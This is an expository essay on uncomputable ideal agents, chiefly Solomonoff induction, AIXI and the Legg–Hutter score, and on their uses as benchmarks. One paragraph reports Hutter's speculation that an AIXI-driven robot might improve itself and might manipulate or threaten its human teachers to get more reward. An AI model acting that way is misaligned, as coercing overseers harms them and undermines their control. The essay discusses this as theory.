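# Uncomputable ideal agents as benchmarks for real AI systems

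## What it means to measure a system against an ideal

Solomonoff induction and AIXI are mathematical definitions of ideal reasoners. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the early 1960s, defines a best possible predictor. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, defines a best possible agent, meaning a system that acts to collect reward. No computer can run either one, but their advocates still compare real AI systems with them, roughly as an engineer compares an engine with the most efficient one that thermodynamics allows.

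The engineer, though, can calculate the efficiency of the perfect engine. The value of a comparison is harder to judge when nobody can calculate the ideal, and discussing it requires some terms from probability and the theory of computation.

### Prediction, loss and regret

A predictor is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, given the symbols seen so far. The simplest example assigns 50% each to 0 and 1, whatever came before.

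Log loss scores a predictor by the probability p it gave to the symbol that came next. The loss is −log₂ p, measured in bits, so a probability of one half gives a loss of one bit and a probability of one eighth gives a loss of three. The loss is zero when p is 1 and infinite when p is 0, which happens when the predictor was certain of a different symbol. The loss on a sequence is the sum of the losses on its symbols.

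The unit, the bit, comes from measuring the length of messages. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, explains it with a race between eight horses. The favourite wins half the time, the next three horses win a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of the time, and four outsiders win one race in 64 each. Someone sending the results of many races can give each horse a codeword of log₂(1/p) bits, where p is its probability of winning, so the favourite gets one bit and each outsider gets six. That code uses two bits a race on average, while a code with equal-length codewords for all eight horses needs three. Accurate probabilities make messages shorter on average, which is why the lengths of files and programs appear so often in a theory of prediction.

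Regret is the loss of one predictor minus the loss of another on the same data. In the horse races, someone who thinks all eight horses are equally likely to win has an average regret of one bit per race relative to someone who knows the odds.

The ideal is easy to compute in some cases, such as predicting the tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown. Write the tosses as 1s and 0s. Laplace's rule gives the next toss a probability of (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) of being a 1, where s is the number of 1s so far and f the number of 0s. If the first eight tosses are all 1s, the rule gives them probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 8/9. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so the product is 1/9 and the total loss is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. A predictor that always gives 50% loses one bit on each toss, or 8 bits in all, so its regret against Laplace's rule is 8 − 3.17 = 4.83 bits.

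Laplace's rule is ideal here in a limited sense. If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset, no predictor has a lower expected loss. On a particular sequence, plenty of predictors can beat it:

| Predictor | Loss on eight 1s | Loss on four 1s and four 0s |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| Laplace's rule | 3.17 bits | 9.30 bits |
| Certain that the next symbol is 1 | 0 bits | infinite |

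On the mixed sequence, the crude 50% rule beats the ideal predictor by 1.30 bits. An ideal predictor can lose on a particular sequence because it is only best on average, over a stated set of possibilities with stated weights. If the weights change, for example to put much more weight on nearly fair coins, a different rule becomes the ideal.

### Acting as well as predicting

An agent acts as well as forecasts, and its actions can affect what happens next. Its policy is a rule that gives its next action for every history of actions, observations and rewards. The environment is a program or probability rule that returns an observation and a reward after each action. The reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing.

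*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates these terms with a game. Two 50-cent coins are tossed, and before they settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The guess is the action, the coins on the table are the observation, the dollar (or nothing) is the reward, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. "Always guess one" is a policy. With fair coins, it earns an average of 50 cents a round, while "always guess two" earns 25, so the second policy's regret relative to the first is 25 cents a round.

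The best policy for fair coins is obvious. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, guessing two earns 81 cents a round and guessing one earns 18. A player who doesn't know which coins are in use does better by keeping count and switching when the evidence warrants it, despite some bad guesses early on. How good that policy is overall depends on how likely each kind of coin was to begin with. As with Laplace's rule, someone has to choose these weights before an ideal is defined. AIXI is the ideal that results when the possible environments include every one that a computer could simulate.

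### Programs and their lengths

The phrase "every one that a computer could simulate" depends on what counts as a computer. The standard definition is the Turing machine, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It is an imaginary device with a fixed table of rules and an endless tape that it reads and writes on. A very simple one changes each 0 on its tape to a 1 and stops at the first blank. In *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, a biography of her late husband, Grace Solomonoff (2026) describes Turing's universal machine as the step that mattered most to him. A universal machine can mimic any other Turing machine when given the right instructions, and a laptop similarly runs whatever software its owner installs.

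The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a universal machine fixed as the reference machine. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because one line of code prints it. The record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record itself will reproduce it. Bédard credits the idea to three people who worked independently in the mid-1960s. Solomonoff was interested in induction, Andrey Kolmogorov in information, and Gregory Chaitin in randomness.

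No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. If a 900-bit program prints a string, the string's complexity is at most 900 bits. To show that it is exactly 900, we would have to rule out every shorter program, including those that have been running for a year and have printed nothing yet. Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a running program will ever stop, which is known as the halting problem. This is why the ideals in this field are uncomputable.

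Out of reach comes in degrees, however.

- A quantity is *computable* if a program can deliver it to any accuracy requested and then stop. Laplace's probabilities are computable, and so is π.
- A quantity is *lower semicomputable* if a program can creep up on it from below without ever overshooting. Take the chance that the reference machine eventually stops when its program consists of coin tosses. One can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the probability of each one that stops. The total never falls and it approaches the true value, but there is no general way to tell how much is still missing.
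- A quantity is *limit-computable* if a program produces estimates that settle on the right value in the end but may rise and fall on the way. Divide one lower semicomputable number by another: both estimates creep upwards, and their quotient can move in either direction.

With a limit-computable quantity, even the assurance that a later estimate is at least as good as an earlier one is gone.

### When nobody can compute the ideal

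Finding the regret in the coin example took one subtraction, but Solomonoff induction's loss can't be computed exactly, so neither can the regret against it. The probability it assigns to a whole sequence is lower semicomputable, which means that estimates of its loss can only fall as computation continues. An analyst might therefore establish that a real predictor is at least 200 bits behind the ideal on some file, but no computation will produce upper bounds that converge to the true gap.

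Hutter's long-running prize for compressing text from Wikipedia is similarly one-sided. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes the contest as a community effort to approximate Kolmogorov complexity on real data. Each new record proves that earlier compressors left regularities unused, but no record can show how much is left to find.

Forecasts of the next symbol are even further from being computable. Each forecast is the probability of the sequence with the new symbol added, divided by the probability of the sequence without it. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), a philosopher's review of the subject, explains that this ratio is only limit-computable. Anyone who uses such a forecast therefore has to stop the computation at some point and accept the current estimate. Sterkenburg points out that if a computable rule decides when to stop, the result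 is another computable predictor. It lacks the guarantee that made the ideal attractive, which is that its forecasts eventually come right on every pattern a computer can generate.

Mathematicians can still prove that the ideal's loss never exceeds a rival's by more than a certain amount, even without knowing either loss on any file. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) treats Solomonoff induction as an idealisation of learning with unlimited computation and proves an upper bound on its regret against any other predictor. We can learn a good deal about the ideal from such results, but not how far a particular neural network falls short of it.

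Defenders of uncomputable ideals reply that people work with unreachable standards all the time. Searching every line of a chess game to its end would give perfect play, but no foreseeable computer could do it. Deep Blue searched a small fraction of those lines, used rules of thumb for the rest, and beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Since no one can run the ideal in either case, defenders question whether it matters that the obstacle is a proof that the ideal can't be computed rather than a shortage of time.

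Whether an ideal is computable matters for measuring systems against it, though perhaps not much for building them. Any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, so a person who takes 60 has used at least 40 too many. A long enough search would find the true value of a chess position and then stop. With an uncomputable ideal, no computation reaches a point where it has settled the answer and can stop, however long it runs.

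### A scale, a target and a forecast

People use an ideal predictor or agent as a scale for scoring systems, a target for designing them, or a model for forecasting how powerful systems will behave. Writers on the subject often shift between these uses, although the ideal must meet different requirements for each.

Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure of intelligence. An IQ score, they observe, compares a person with a population. That would work badly for machines, because some could outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the population changes with every advance in technology. The Legg–Hutter score instead gives each agent a number, with AIXI at the top. A scale only has to rank systems sensibly, so nobody needs to build anything that resembles AIXI.

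When the ideal serves as a target, designers simplify it until it can run. In *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Ray Solomonoff describes the practical counterpart of his uncomputable theory as a series of increasingly powerful approximations, each limited to the available resources. This use of the ideal has a stricter requirement, because a target is worth pursuing only if feasible steps towards it make systems better.

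Forecasting requires an even closer match between the ideal and the real system. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, living in society and rewarded partly for its own "well-being" (such as a charged battery) and partly by human teachers. He thinks it probably wouldn't hack its own reward, the machine equivalent of taking drugs, because the long-term reward would be small, but that it probably would improve itself. He also lists manipulating or threatening the teacher as possible ways to get more reward. Because AIXI has an exact definition, Hutter hopes that mathematics can eventually give definite answers about the social behaviour of superintelligent machines. But an answer about AIXI applies to a real machine only if the machine behaves as AIXI does in the relevant respect, and a high score doesn't establish that.

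An ideal can serve one of these purposes well and others badly, as the Rubik's cube shows. The shortest solution is a good scale for measuring human solvers. It is a poor target for them, because people get fast by memorising sequences for each stage of the puzzle, and those methods take far more than 20 moves. It is also nearly useless for predicting a champion's next move.

In a 1997 passage quoted by Sterkenburg, Ray Solomonoff wrote that algorithmic probability, the quantity behind Solomonoff induction, "can serve as a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". He was referring only to prediction. In another report that year, he called algorithmic probability an ideal theoretical solution to the problem of induction and added that anything so accurate had to be uncomputable. Grace Solomonoff recalls him insisting that uncomputability was a feature and not a bug. His reason was that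 any computable method permanently excludes some possible explanations of the data, even with infinite time to search, while his method still considered them.

The epilogue of Hutter's 2012 survey applies the phrase to agents, calling AIXI a gold standard that practical general-purpose AI programs "should aim for". The phrase is still in use. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that AIXI is regarded as a theoretical gold standard for single-agent general reinforcement learning because it considers what are arguably the most general environments. The paper also warns that a badly chosen prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally.

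*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, places "Universal AI", the theory built around AIXI, at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence. The report treats this ideal as the top of a scale, and also uses it as part of the formal grounding for discussing what may happen after AI reaches human level.

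## The ideal predictor

Textbooks usually define Solomonoff induction for sequences of 0s and 1s, and they do so in two ways that look unrelated. One is based on feeding random bits to a computer, and the other on averaging the forecasts of an infinite list of hypotheses.

### Random bits as programs

Suppose the reference machine reads its program from a tape, with each bit set by a fair coin flip. The machine reads in one direction only and can't erase what it has printed. The universal prior M gives each finite sequence x the probability that the machine's output begins with x.

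The chance that the first 20 tosses give a particular 20-bit program is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. If that program prints x, then M(x) is at least 2⁻²⁰, however long x is. By contrast, the chance of tossing a given 1,000-bit sequence directly is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, a decimal with 301 zeros after the point. Sequences with short programs are therefore far more probable under M than under plain coin tossing.

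M(x) is the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x. To avoid double counting, the sum leaves out any program that only adds surplus bits to the end of another. Patternless sequences also get a little probability, because one program copies the rest of its tape to the output. If that program takes 10 bits, every 1,000-bit sequence has a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰¹⁰.

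In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) based the prior probability of a sequence on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print it. He admitted that the paper contained few rigorous results. The modern definition owes much to Leonid Levin, and *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* credits his work with fixing a flaw in Solomonoff's original definition.

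### A weighted mixture

The second definition is easier to follow with only two hypotheses. Consider a mixture that gives half its weight to a rule that always assigns a 1 a probability of 50%, and half to a rule that always assigns it 100%. The mixture gives eight 1s a probability of ½ × 1/256 + ½ × 1 = 0.502, a loss of 0.99 bits. It gives a sequence of four 1s and four 0s a probability of ½ × 1/256, a loss of 9 bits. In both cases, the mixture loses at most one bit more than the better rule.

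The mixture also learns from each symbol by multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the symbol, then rescaling the weights. After eight 1s, the 50% rule has lost nearly all its weight, and the mixture gives another 1 a probability of 99.8%.

Solomonoff induction does the same with every semicomputable hypothesis, meaning every rule whose probabilities for sequences a program can approach from below. Call the hypotheses ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on, and give each a positive weight, with the weights adding up to no more than one. Then

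M(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …

The two definitions agree because of how a universal machine reads its tape. The tape begins with a header that specifies which machine to simulate, and the rest is that machine's input. If the tape is filled with random bits, a given 12-bit header appears with probability 2⁻¹², and the universal machine then behaves like the specified machine running on random bits. That machine's output follows one of the semicomputable hypotheses, so that hypothesis has a weight of 2⁻¹². Summing over all headers gives the mixture.

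Researchers had long known that the two constructions agree up to a constant factor. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that the constructions define exactly the same set of priors. If a program can approach the weights of such a mixture from below, some universal machine fed with coin tosses produces that mixture.

### The missing probability

M(x0) and M(x1) always add up to less than M(x), even though any next symbol must be a 0 or a 1, because the machine may print x and then nothing more. Some programs halt at that point, and others run forever without printing another symbol. If M(x) were 0.10 and the two continuations had probabilities 0.06 and 0.03, the missing 0.01 would be the probability that the output ends at x. Mathematicians call a rule with this kind of shortfall a *semimeasure*.

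Wood and colleagues show why the leak is never zero. Any program that prints x can be made to print x and no more by putting a short instruction in front of it to stop after as many symbols as x has. Random bits will sometimes form the resulting program.

The probability that the ideal predictor assigns to no further output approaches zero as the sequence continues. Solomonoff proved in 2008 that the expected sum of these probabilities over an infinite sequence is at most k ln 2, where k is the Kolmogorov complexity of the distribution that generated the data. If k is 20 bits, the expected sum is at most 13.9.

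Some writers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the sequence ends, or even that the universe ends. Sterkenburg doubts this, because anyone who takes that possibility seriously could encode it in the sequence itself. On this view, the missing probability is mainly a formal necessity, and the reason for it is in Putnam's argument, below.

### Why no rival can win by much

The central guarantee takes three lines. Let ν be any hypothesis in the mixture and w its weight.

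1. M(x) ≥ w × ν(x), because M(x) is a sum that contains w × ν(x) and no negative terms.
2. −log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + log₂(1/w), taking the negative logarithm of both sides.
3. The regret of M against ν is therefore at most log₂(1/w) bits.

The first line is called dominance. The derivation does not depend on the length or source of x, so the bound holds for every sequence, however long, even if an adversary picks the symbols. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* gives the weight as 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the hypothesis, so the bound is K bits.

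Suppose a 20-bit program prints a certain 1,000-bit sequence. Guessing 50% every time loses 1,000 bits. A predictor that runs the true program loses nothing, and Solomonoff induction loses at most 20 bits. If the same program goes on to print a million bits, guessing loses a million and the ideal still loses at most 20. (The figure of 20 depends on the reference machine, and the same pattern might need a much longer program on another one.)

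The bound also covers probabilistic hypotheses. Suppose ν gives every symbol a 90% probability of being a 1 and has weight 2⁻²⁰. On a sequence with 900 1s and 100 0s, ν loses 469 bits, so the ideal predictor loses at most 489.

When ν generates the data, the ideal predictor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected sum of the squared differences between the two is at most ½ ln(1/w). With a weight of 2⁻²⁰, this bound is about 6.9 for the entire infinite sequence, so the differences must shrink towards zero with probability one. This guarantee is weaker than the regret bound, which holds for every sequence.

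If a rival's code contains a million random bits, the simple bound allows it to beat the ideal by about a million bits. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* proves a much tighter bound. Up to a constant, a rival can win only by the amount of information about the data that its code contains and the ideal lacks. Random bits unrelated to the data don't raise this bound. A rival can still beat the ideal by nearly 1,000 bits on 1,000 coin tosses, but only if its code contains something close to a record of the tosses.

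The derivation of Solomonoff induction needs only a positive weight for every hypothesis. It therefore gives less support than one might think to the idea, often repeated, that Solomonoff induction is a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Sterkenburg points out that feeding suitable universal machines tosses of a biased coin produces the same set of priors as using a fair one, even though equally long programs need not be equally probable with a biased coin. The proof relies on dominance, but program length affects the size of the bound, and a bound of 20 bits is far more useful than one of 20 billion.

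### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computable predictor can have the same guarantee. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed this in 1963, in an attack on Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam wanted an ideal method to be computable and to pick up every computable pattern eventually, but no method can meet both requirements.

Take any computable predictor and build a sequence as follows.

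1. Compute the probability it gives to the first symbol being a 1.
2. If the answer is above 50%, write a 0. Otherwise write a 1.
3. Feed the sequence so far back into the predictor, compute its next forecast, and choose the next symbol by the same rule.
4. Carry on for ever.

The predictor never assigns more than 50% probability to the symbol that comes next, so it loses at least one bit on every symbol. The sequence is computable, since a program can generate it using the predictor's own code and a few extra lines. Another predictor could run that program and lose nothing, so the first predictor's regret is at least 1,000 bits after 1,000 symbols and grows without limit.

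A simple alternating sequence defeats Laplace's rule. The rule first gives a probability of 1/2 that the next symbol is a 1, so the recipe produces a 1. The probability then rises to 2/3, so the recipe produces a 0, and the probability returns to 1/2. Continuing this way gives 101010…. After 1,000 symbols, Laplace's rule has lost about 1,005 bits, slightly more than the 1,000 bits lost by blind guessing.

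A programmer could add a check for alternating symbols, but the patched rule is still a computable predictor, so the recipe produces another sequence that defeats it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* notes that the opponent needs only about as much computing time as the predictor it defeats. Adding more of these opponents to a mixture makes the mixture much slower and never removes the problem.

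Putnam thought that scientists could avoid this problem by proposing theories, keeping the first one that fits the data, and replacing it when it fails. If somebody eventually proposes the right theory, this method will settle on it. Putnam thought Carnap's approach, by contrast, implied that "Science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)."

Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, replies that this method relies on theories supplied from outside. No program can list all the computable hypotheses without also including some that fail to produce a prediction, so a complete supply of theories is uncomputable. A mixture given the same supply would do just as well. So scientists are in the same position as Carnap, unless their imagination does something that no computer can.

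### The price of escaping

Putnam's recipe doesn't work on Solomonoff induction, because nobody can carry out its first step. The argument instead proves that M is uncomputable. If a program could compute M, the recipe would produce a computable sequence on which M lost at least one bit per symbol, violating the regret bound.

Levin's framework was meant to preserve a weaker kind of computability. A program can list every Turing machine if the list may include machines that stall. Stalled machines leave some probability unassigned, so if hypotheses are allowed to have probabilities that sum to less than one, a program can list every semicomputable hypothesis and mix them. The mixture is also semicomputable, so it belongs to the class of hypotheses it dominates. Putnam's argument had shown that this is impossible for computable hypotheses.

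Sterkenburg argues that this escape fails for forecasts. Each forecast is a ratio of two values of M, and a variation on Putnam's recipe proves that the ratio isn't lower semicomputable.

Suppose a program could approach the ideal predictor's forecasts from below. We could use it to build a sequence that starts with 1s, improving the estimates for longer and longer runs until one puts the probability of another 1 above 50%. This must happen eventually, because an endless run of 1s is computable and the ideal predictor learns it. The true forecast must also be above 50%, since estimates from below never exceed it. We then write a 0 and return to writing 1s until another estimate exceeds 50%, repeating this forever. The sequence is computable, yet the ideal predictor is wrong infinitely often and loses more than one bit each time. This contradicts the regret bound, so no such program exists.

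The trick fails against a limit-computable forecast because an estimate can rise above 50% and later fall back. The builder of the sequence therefore never knows when it is safe to write the 0, and anyone using the forecast never knows when to trust it.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) works out the consequences of trying to repair the leak. Solomonoff's own method, normalisation, rescales the probabilities of the two continuations so that they add up correctly, without changing their ratio. A more drastic repair removes every program that ever stops producing output.

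| Version of the prior | Probability of a whole sequence | Forecast of the next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with the leak | Lower semicomputable | Limit-computable |
| Normalised | Limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| Silent programs removed | Not limit-computable on some reference machines | Not limit-computable on some reference machines |

Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal is useless in practice unless it is at least limit-computable. The first two versions are limit-computable, but the third is not always.

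Sterkenburg argues that even the first two don't amount to a universal method. If limit-computable predictors count as methods, Putnam's argument applies to them too, and each fails to learn some limit-computable sequence. If computability doesn't matter, a plain mixture of computable hypotheses would be simpler, and its probabilities would sum to one. Sterkenburg concludes that no universal prediction method can exist.

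That seems right about methods, but a benchmark only has to dominate the predictors that somebody could build, and those are computable. The leaky version also has an advantage over the simpler mixture, because its probabilities can be approximated from below, and without such estimates we couldn't say anything about the ideal's loss on a particular file. A universal prior without the leak can't be approximated this way. Its probabilities for all sequences of a given length would add up to one, so approximating each from below would also limit each from above. That would make the prior computable, which Putnam's argument rules out.

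### What the bound is worth to a yardstick

The guarantee limits how much any computable predictor can outperform the ideal one. If a predictor's program takes up one megabyte (8 million bits), including all its stored numbers, its total log loss can be at most about 8 million bits lower than the ideal predictor's. Over a trillion symbols, that comes to 0.000008 bits per symbol. The bound is too loose to be useful for a file of a few thousand symbols.

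The bound also means that when someone finds a good program, we learn something about other predictors. Suppose a predictor loses 700 bits on a 1,000-bit file, and someone finds a 20-bit program that prints the file. The ideal predictor loses at most 20 bits, so the other predictor is at least 680 bits behind it. The bound doesn't limit how far ahead the ideal predictor can be, and Putnam's sequences show that the gap can grow for ever.

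The bound also doesn't give a point in the sequence after which the ideal predictor will always predict well. If a 20-bit program generates the data, the predictor can give the correct symbol a probability of 50% or less at most 20 times in the whole infinite sequence. It can give it 1% or less at most three times, since each of those errors uses at least 6.64 of the 20 bits. But these errors can come at any point. A short program can print a googol of 1s and then switch to 0s, by which time the predictor will be almost certain of another 1. The longest delay that programs of k bits can produce before such a switch grows faster than any computable function of k, so no formula can use a program's length to calculate when the last large error must have occurred.

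## The ideal agent and the intelligence score

AIXI combines Solomonoff induction, a predictor that estimates what would follow each possible course of action, with a planner that picks the action with the highest expected reward. An agent's Legg–Hutter score is the reward it would collect under the same kind of predictor, so AIXI gets the top score.

### From prediction to action

Solomonoff induction mixes hypotheses about a sequence. AIXI mixes hypotheses about environments, which take actions as input and return percepts. (A percept is an observation and a reward together.) If the environments are ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, the mixture ξ is

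ξ(percepts | actions) = w₁ν₁(percepts | actions) + w₂ν₂(percepts | actions) + …

The bar means "given". The weights change after each percept, as the ideal predictor's weights do after each symbol. The agent's actions don't change the weights, because an environment assigns probabilities only to percepts.

The planner works through a tree of possible futures. Suppose an agent has four pulls on a machine with two levers. The left lever always pays 0.5. The right lever either pays 1 every time or nothing every time, and the agent gives the generous version a probability of 1/4. For a single pull, the left lever is better, with 0.5 against an expected 0.25. Over four pulls, it is better to start with the right one:

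1. If the first pull pays 1, the best plan is to stay with the right lever, for a total of 4.
2. If it pays nothing, the best plan is to pull the left lever three times, for a total of 1.5.
3. The average is ¼ × 4 + ¾ × 1.5 = 2.125, compared with 2 for pulling the left lever throughout.

The agent explores here without any built-in curiosity, because what it learns from the first pull pays off further down the tree.

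Hutter put the mixture and the tree into one line. In cycle k, AIXI takes the action

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−length of q)

The brackets after each max and Σ show what it ranges over.

- aₖ, oₖ and rₖ are the action, observation and reward in cycle k, and m is the last cycle that counts.
- Each max picks the best action at its point in the tree. The "arg" in front of the first one means that the formula returns the action itself and not its value.
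- Each Σ(or) adds up the results over every percept that could come next. Together with the weights at the end of the line, this amounts to taking an average.
- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward from now until the end.
- q is any program that prints exactly the percepts o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ when the reference machine runs it on the actions a₁ to aₘ. Programs that contradict what has already happened therefore drop out.
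- 2^(−length of q) is the program's weight, which halves with each extra bit.

The maxima and sums alternate because the agent chooses its actions but not the percepts that follow. The programs are deterministic, but Hutter points out that a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones. The formula doesn't need to divide by the probability of the history so far, since that would scale every option by the same number.

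Even someone who knew all the weights couldn't use the formula to plan far ahead. With two possible actions and two possible percepts per cycle, a tree covering 20 cycles has 4²⁰ branches, or about a trillion.

A fixed last cycle is awkward for an agent that might run indefinitely. The usual alternative is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward by γ for each cycle of delay. In the modern version, given in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026), the value of a policy is the expected total of (1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …), and AIXI is the policy with the highest value in the mixture ξ. The factor 1 − γ keeps values between 0 and 1 if the rewards are. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that is ten cycles away counts as 0.42, and the agent looks about 20 cycles ahead.

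### The Legg–Hutter score

Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their score for a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where μ runs over the computable environments, K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the policy can expect there. They avoided discounting because the score would then depend on γ, and for any horizon some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Instead, they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. One of their examples pays 2⁻ᵏ in cycle k if the agent's action differs from its previous one.

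AIXI's top score follows from the definitions, without any facts about how AIXI behaves. A policy's score is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments, which is the same as its value in their mixture, ξ. AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest value in ξ, so it has the highest score.

AIXI is guaranteed the highest score only if the agent and the score use the same set of environments and the same weights, and therefore the same reference machine. With different machines, AIXI can score close to the minimum. Legg and Hutter's original set of environments is slightly narrower than AIXI's, so *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) restates the score with AIXI's own set and explicit discounting.

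Legg and Hutter also consider simpler agents, because a definition could put AIXI first and still rank the rest absurdly. An agent that acts at random does badly. A basic learner keeps a table of which actions brought reward after which observations. 90% of the time it chooses the action that looks best, and otherwise it acts at random. They argue that this learner scores higher than both the random agent and Deep Blue, which can only play chess. Remembering two cycles instead of one should raise the score again, as should planning two rewards ahead. They illustrate planning with a playground slide, where climbing brings no reward but sliding down brings 16 times as much as resting at the bottom.

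This order is sensible, but Legg and Hutter reached it by informal argument, without calculating any scores. They didn't know where to place humans, because so much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses.

No computable agent can match AIXI's score, but Leike and Hutter prove that some come as close as we like. With γ = 0.95, rewards after the 90th cycle make up less than 1% of the total value, so a table of AIXI's actions for the first 90 cycles would score within 0.01 of AIXI. The table is finite, so a program containing it exists, although nobody can work out the entries. Legg and Hutter accept that a giant look-up table could count as highly intelligent, because their score depends only on what an agent achieves.

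### Why simple environments dominate

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 8 bits, and two agents, A and B.

| Environment | Weight | A's reward | B's reward | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2250 | 0.1750 |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0125 | 0.0563 |
| 8 bits | 1/256 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0004 | 0.0035 |
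| Total | | | | 0.2379 | 0.2348 |

A scores higher, although it nearly fails in two of the three environments and B does well in all three. A's small lead in the simplest environment counts for 0.05 points, while B's much larger leads in the other two count for less than 0.047 combined. A plain average of the rewards would give A 0.40 and B 0.83.

Alexander (2019) objects in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

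He is right that environments beyond some level of complexity must have little combined weight, because all the weights sum to at most one. But the 100-bit figure is best read as an illustration. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight but can nearly double the number of environments, so their combined weight falls much more slowly than the table suggests. The point at which it becomes negligible depends on the reference machine.

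Simple environments aren't necessarily easy, either. A short program can play perfect chess by searching every line to the end. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long that search takes, so an environment that rewards the agent for drawing against this program is simple but very hard. Conversely, Legg and Hutter describe a complex environment that always gives the maximum reward, whatever the agent does. They weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because they want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, which they consider part of intelligence. For example, an intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

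*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without Occam's razor, the weights in the table need some other justification, and A's higher score depends entirely on those weights.

Alexander's own proposal is to have each environment vote for the agent that earns more in it. The margin doesn't matter, as in chess ratings. In a simple count of the three environments above, B wins by two votes to one. Infinitely many votes can't simply be counted, so he uses a free ultrafilter, a mathematical device that specifies which sets of voters are large enough to win. No finite set is large enough. The original score favours simple environments, but if each environment votes once, this method gives them no weight. Every environment of up to 100 bits could vote for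 A without affecting the result. The method is also even less practical than the original score, because logicians have proved that no one can construct a specific free ultrafilter.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

AIXI's top score depends on the weights, so its supporters looked for a kind of optimality that doesn't depend on them. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is, including one that does nothing.

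The proof uses a "buddy environment" to defend each policy. Suppose an agent always pulls the left lever, and a rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

1. The two must act differently at some point, or they would earn the same. Say they first differ in cycle 10, when the rival pulls the right lever.
2. Build an environment that repeats the percepts of the first nine cycles. From cycle 10 on, it pays 1 forever to an agent that pulled the left lever in that cycle, and 0 forever to any other.
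3. The rival does worse there, so it isn't at least as good everywhere.

This works for any policy, even an uncomputable one, because the buddy environment only has to store a finite history and one action. The environment is therefore computable and belongs to the set. Pareto optimality can't distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing when the set of environments is this large.

### Optimal in the long run

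A more demanding standard is that an agent should eventually learn to do as well as possible. At any moment, its shortfall is the value of the best policy from its current position minus the value of its own policy. *Strong asymptotic optimality* requires the shortfall to shrink to zero in every computable environment. *Weak asymptotic optimality* requires only that the average shortfall over time shrink to zero, so the agent can keep making serious mistakes forever as long as they become rare enough.

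AIXI has neither property. Hutter had conjectured that it was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. The two levers show how this happens. With γ = 0.95, trying the right lever is worthwhile only if the probability that it gives a reward of 1 is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. An agent that starts with an estimate of 4% will pull the left lever. Because it learns nothing about the right lever, its estimate stays at 4% and it keeps pulling the left lever forever. If the right lever does give 1, the agent gets half the reward it could have had, even though each decision was the best one given its prior.

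AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but it may never learn what rewards other policies would have produced.

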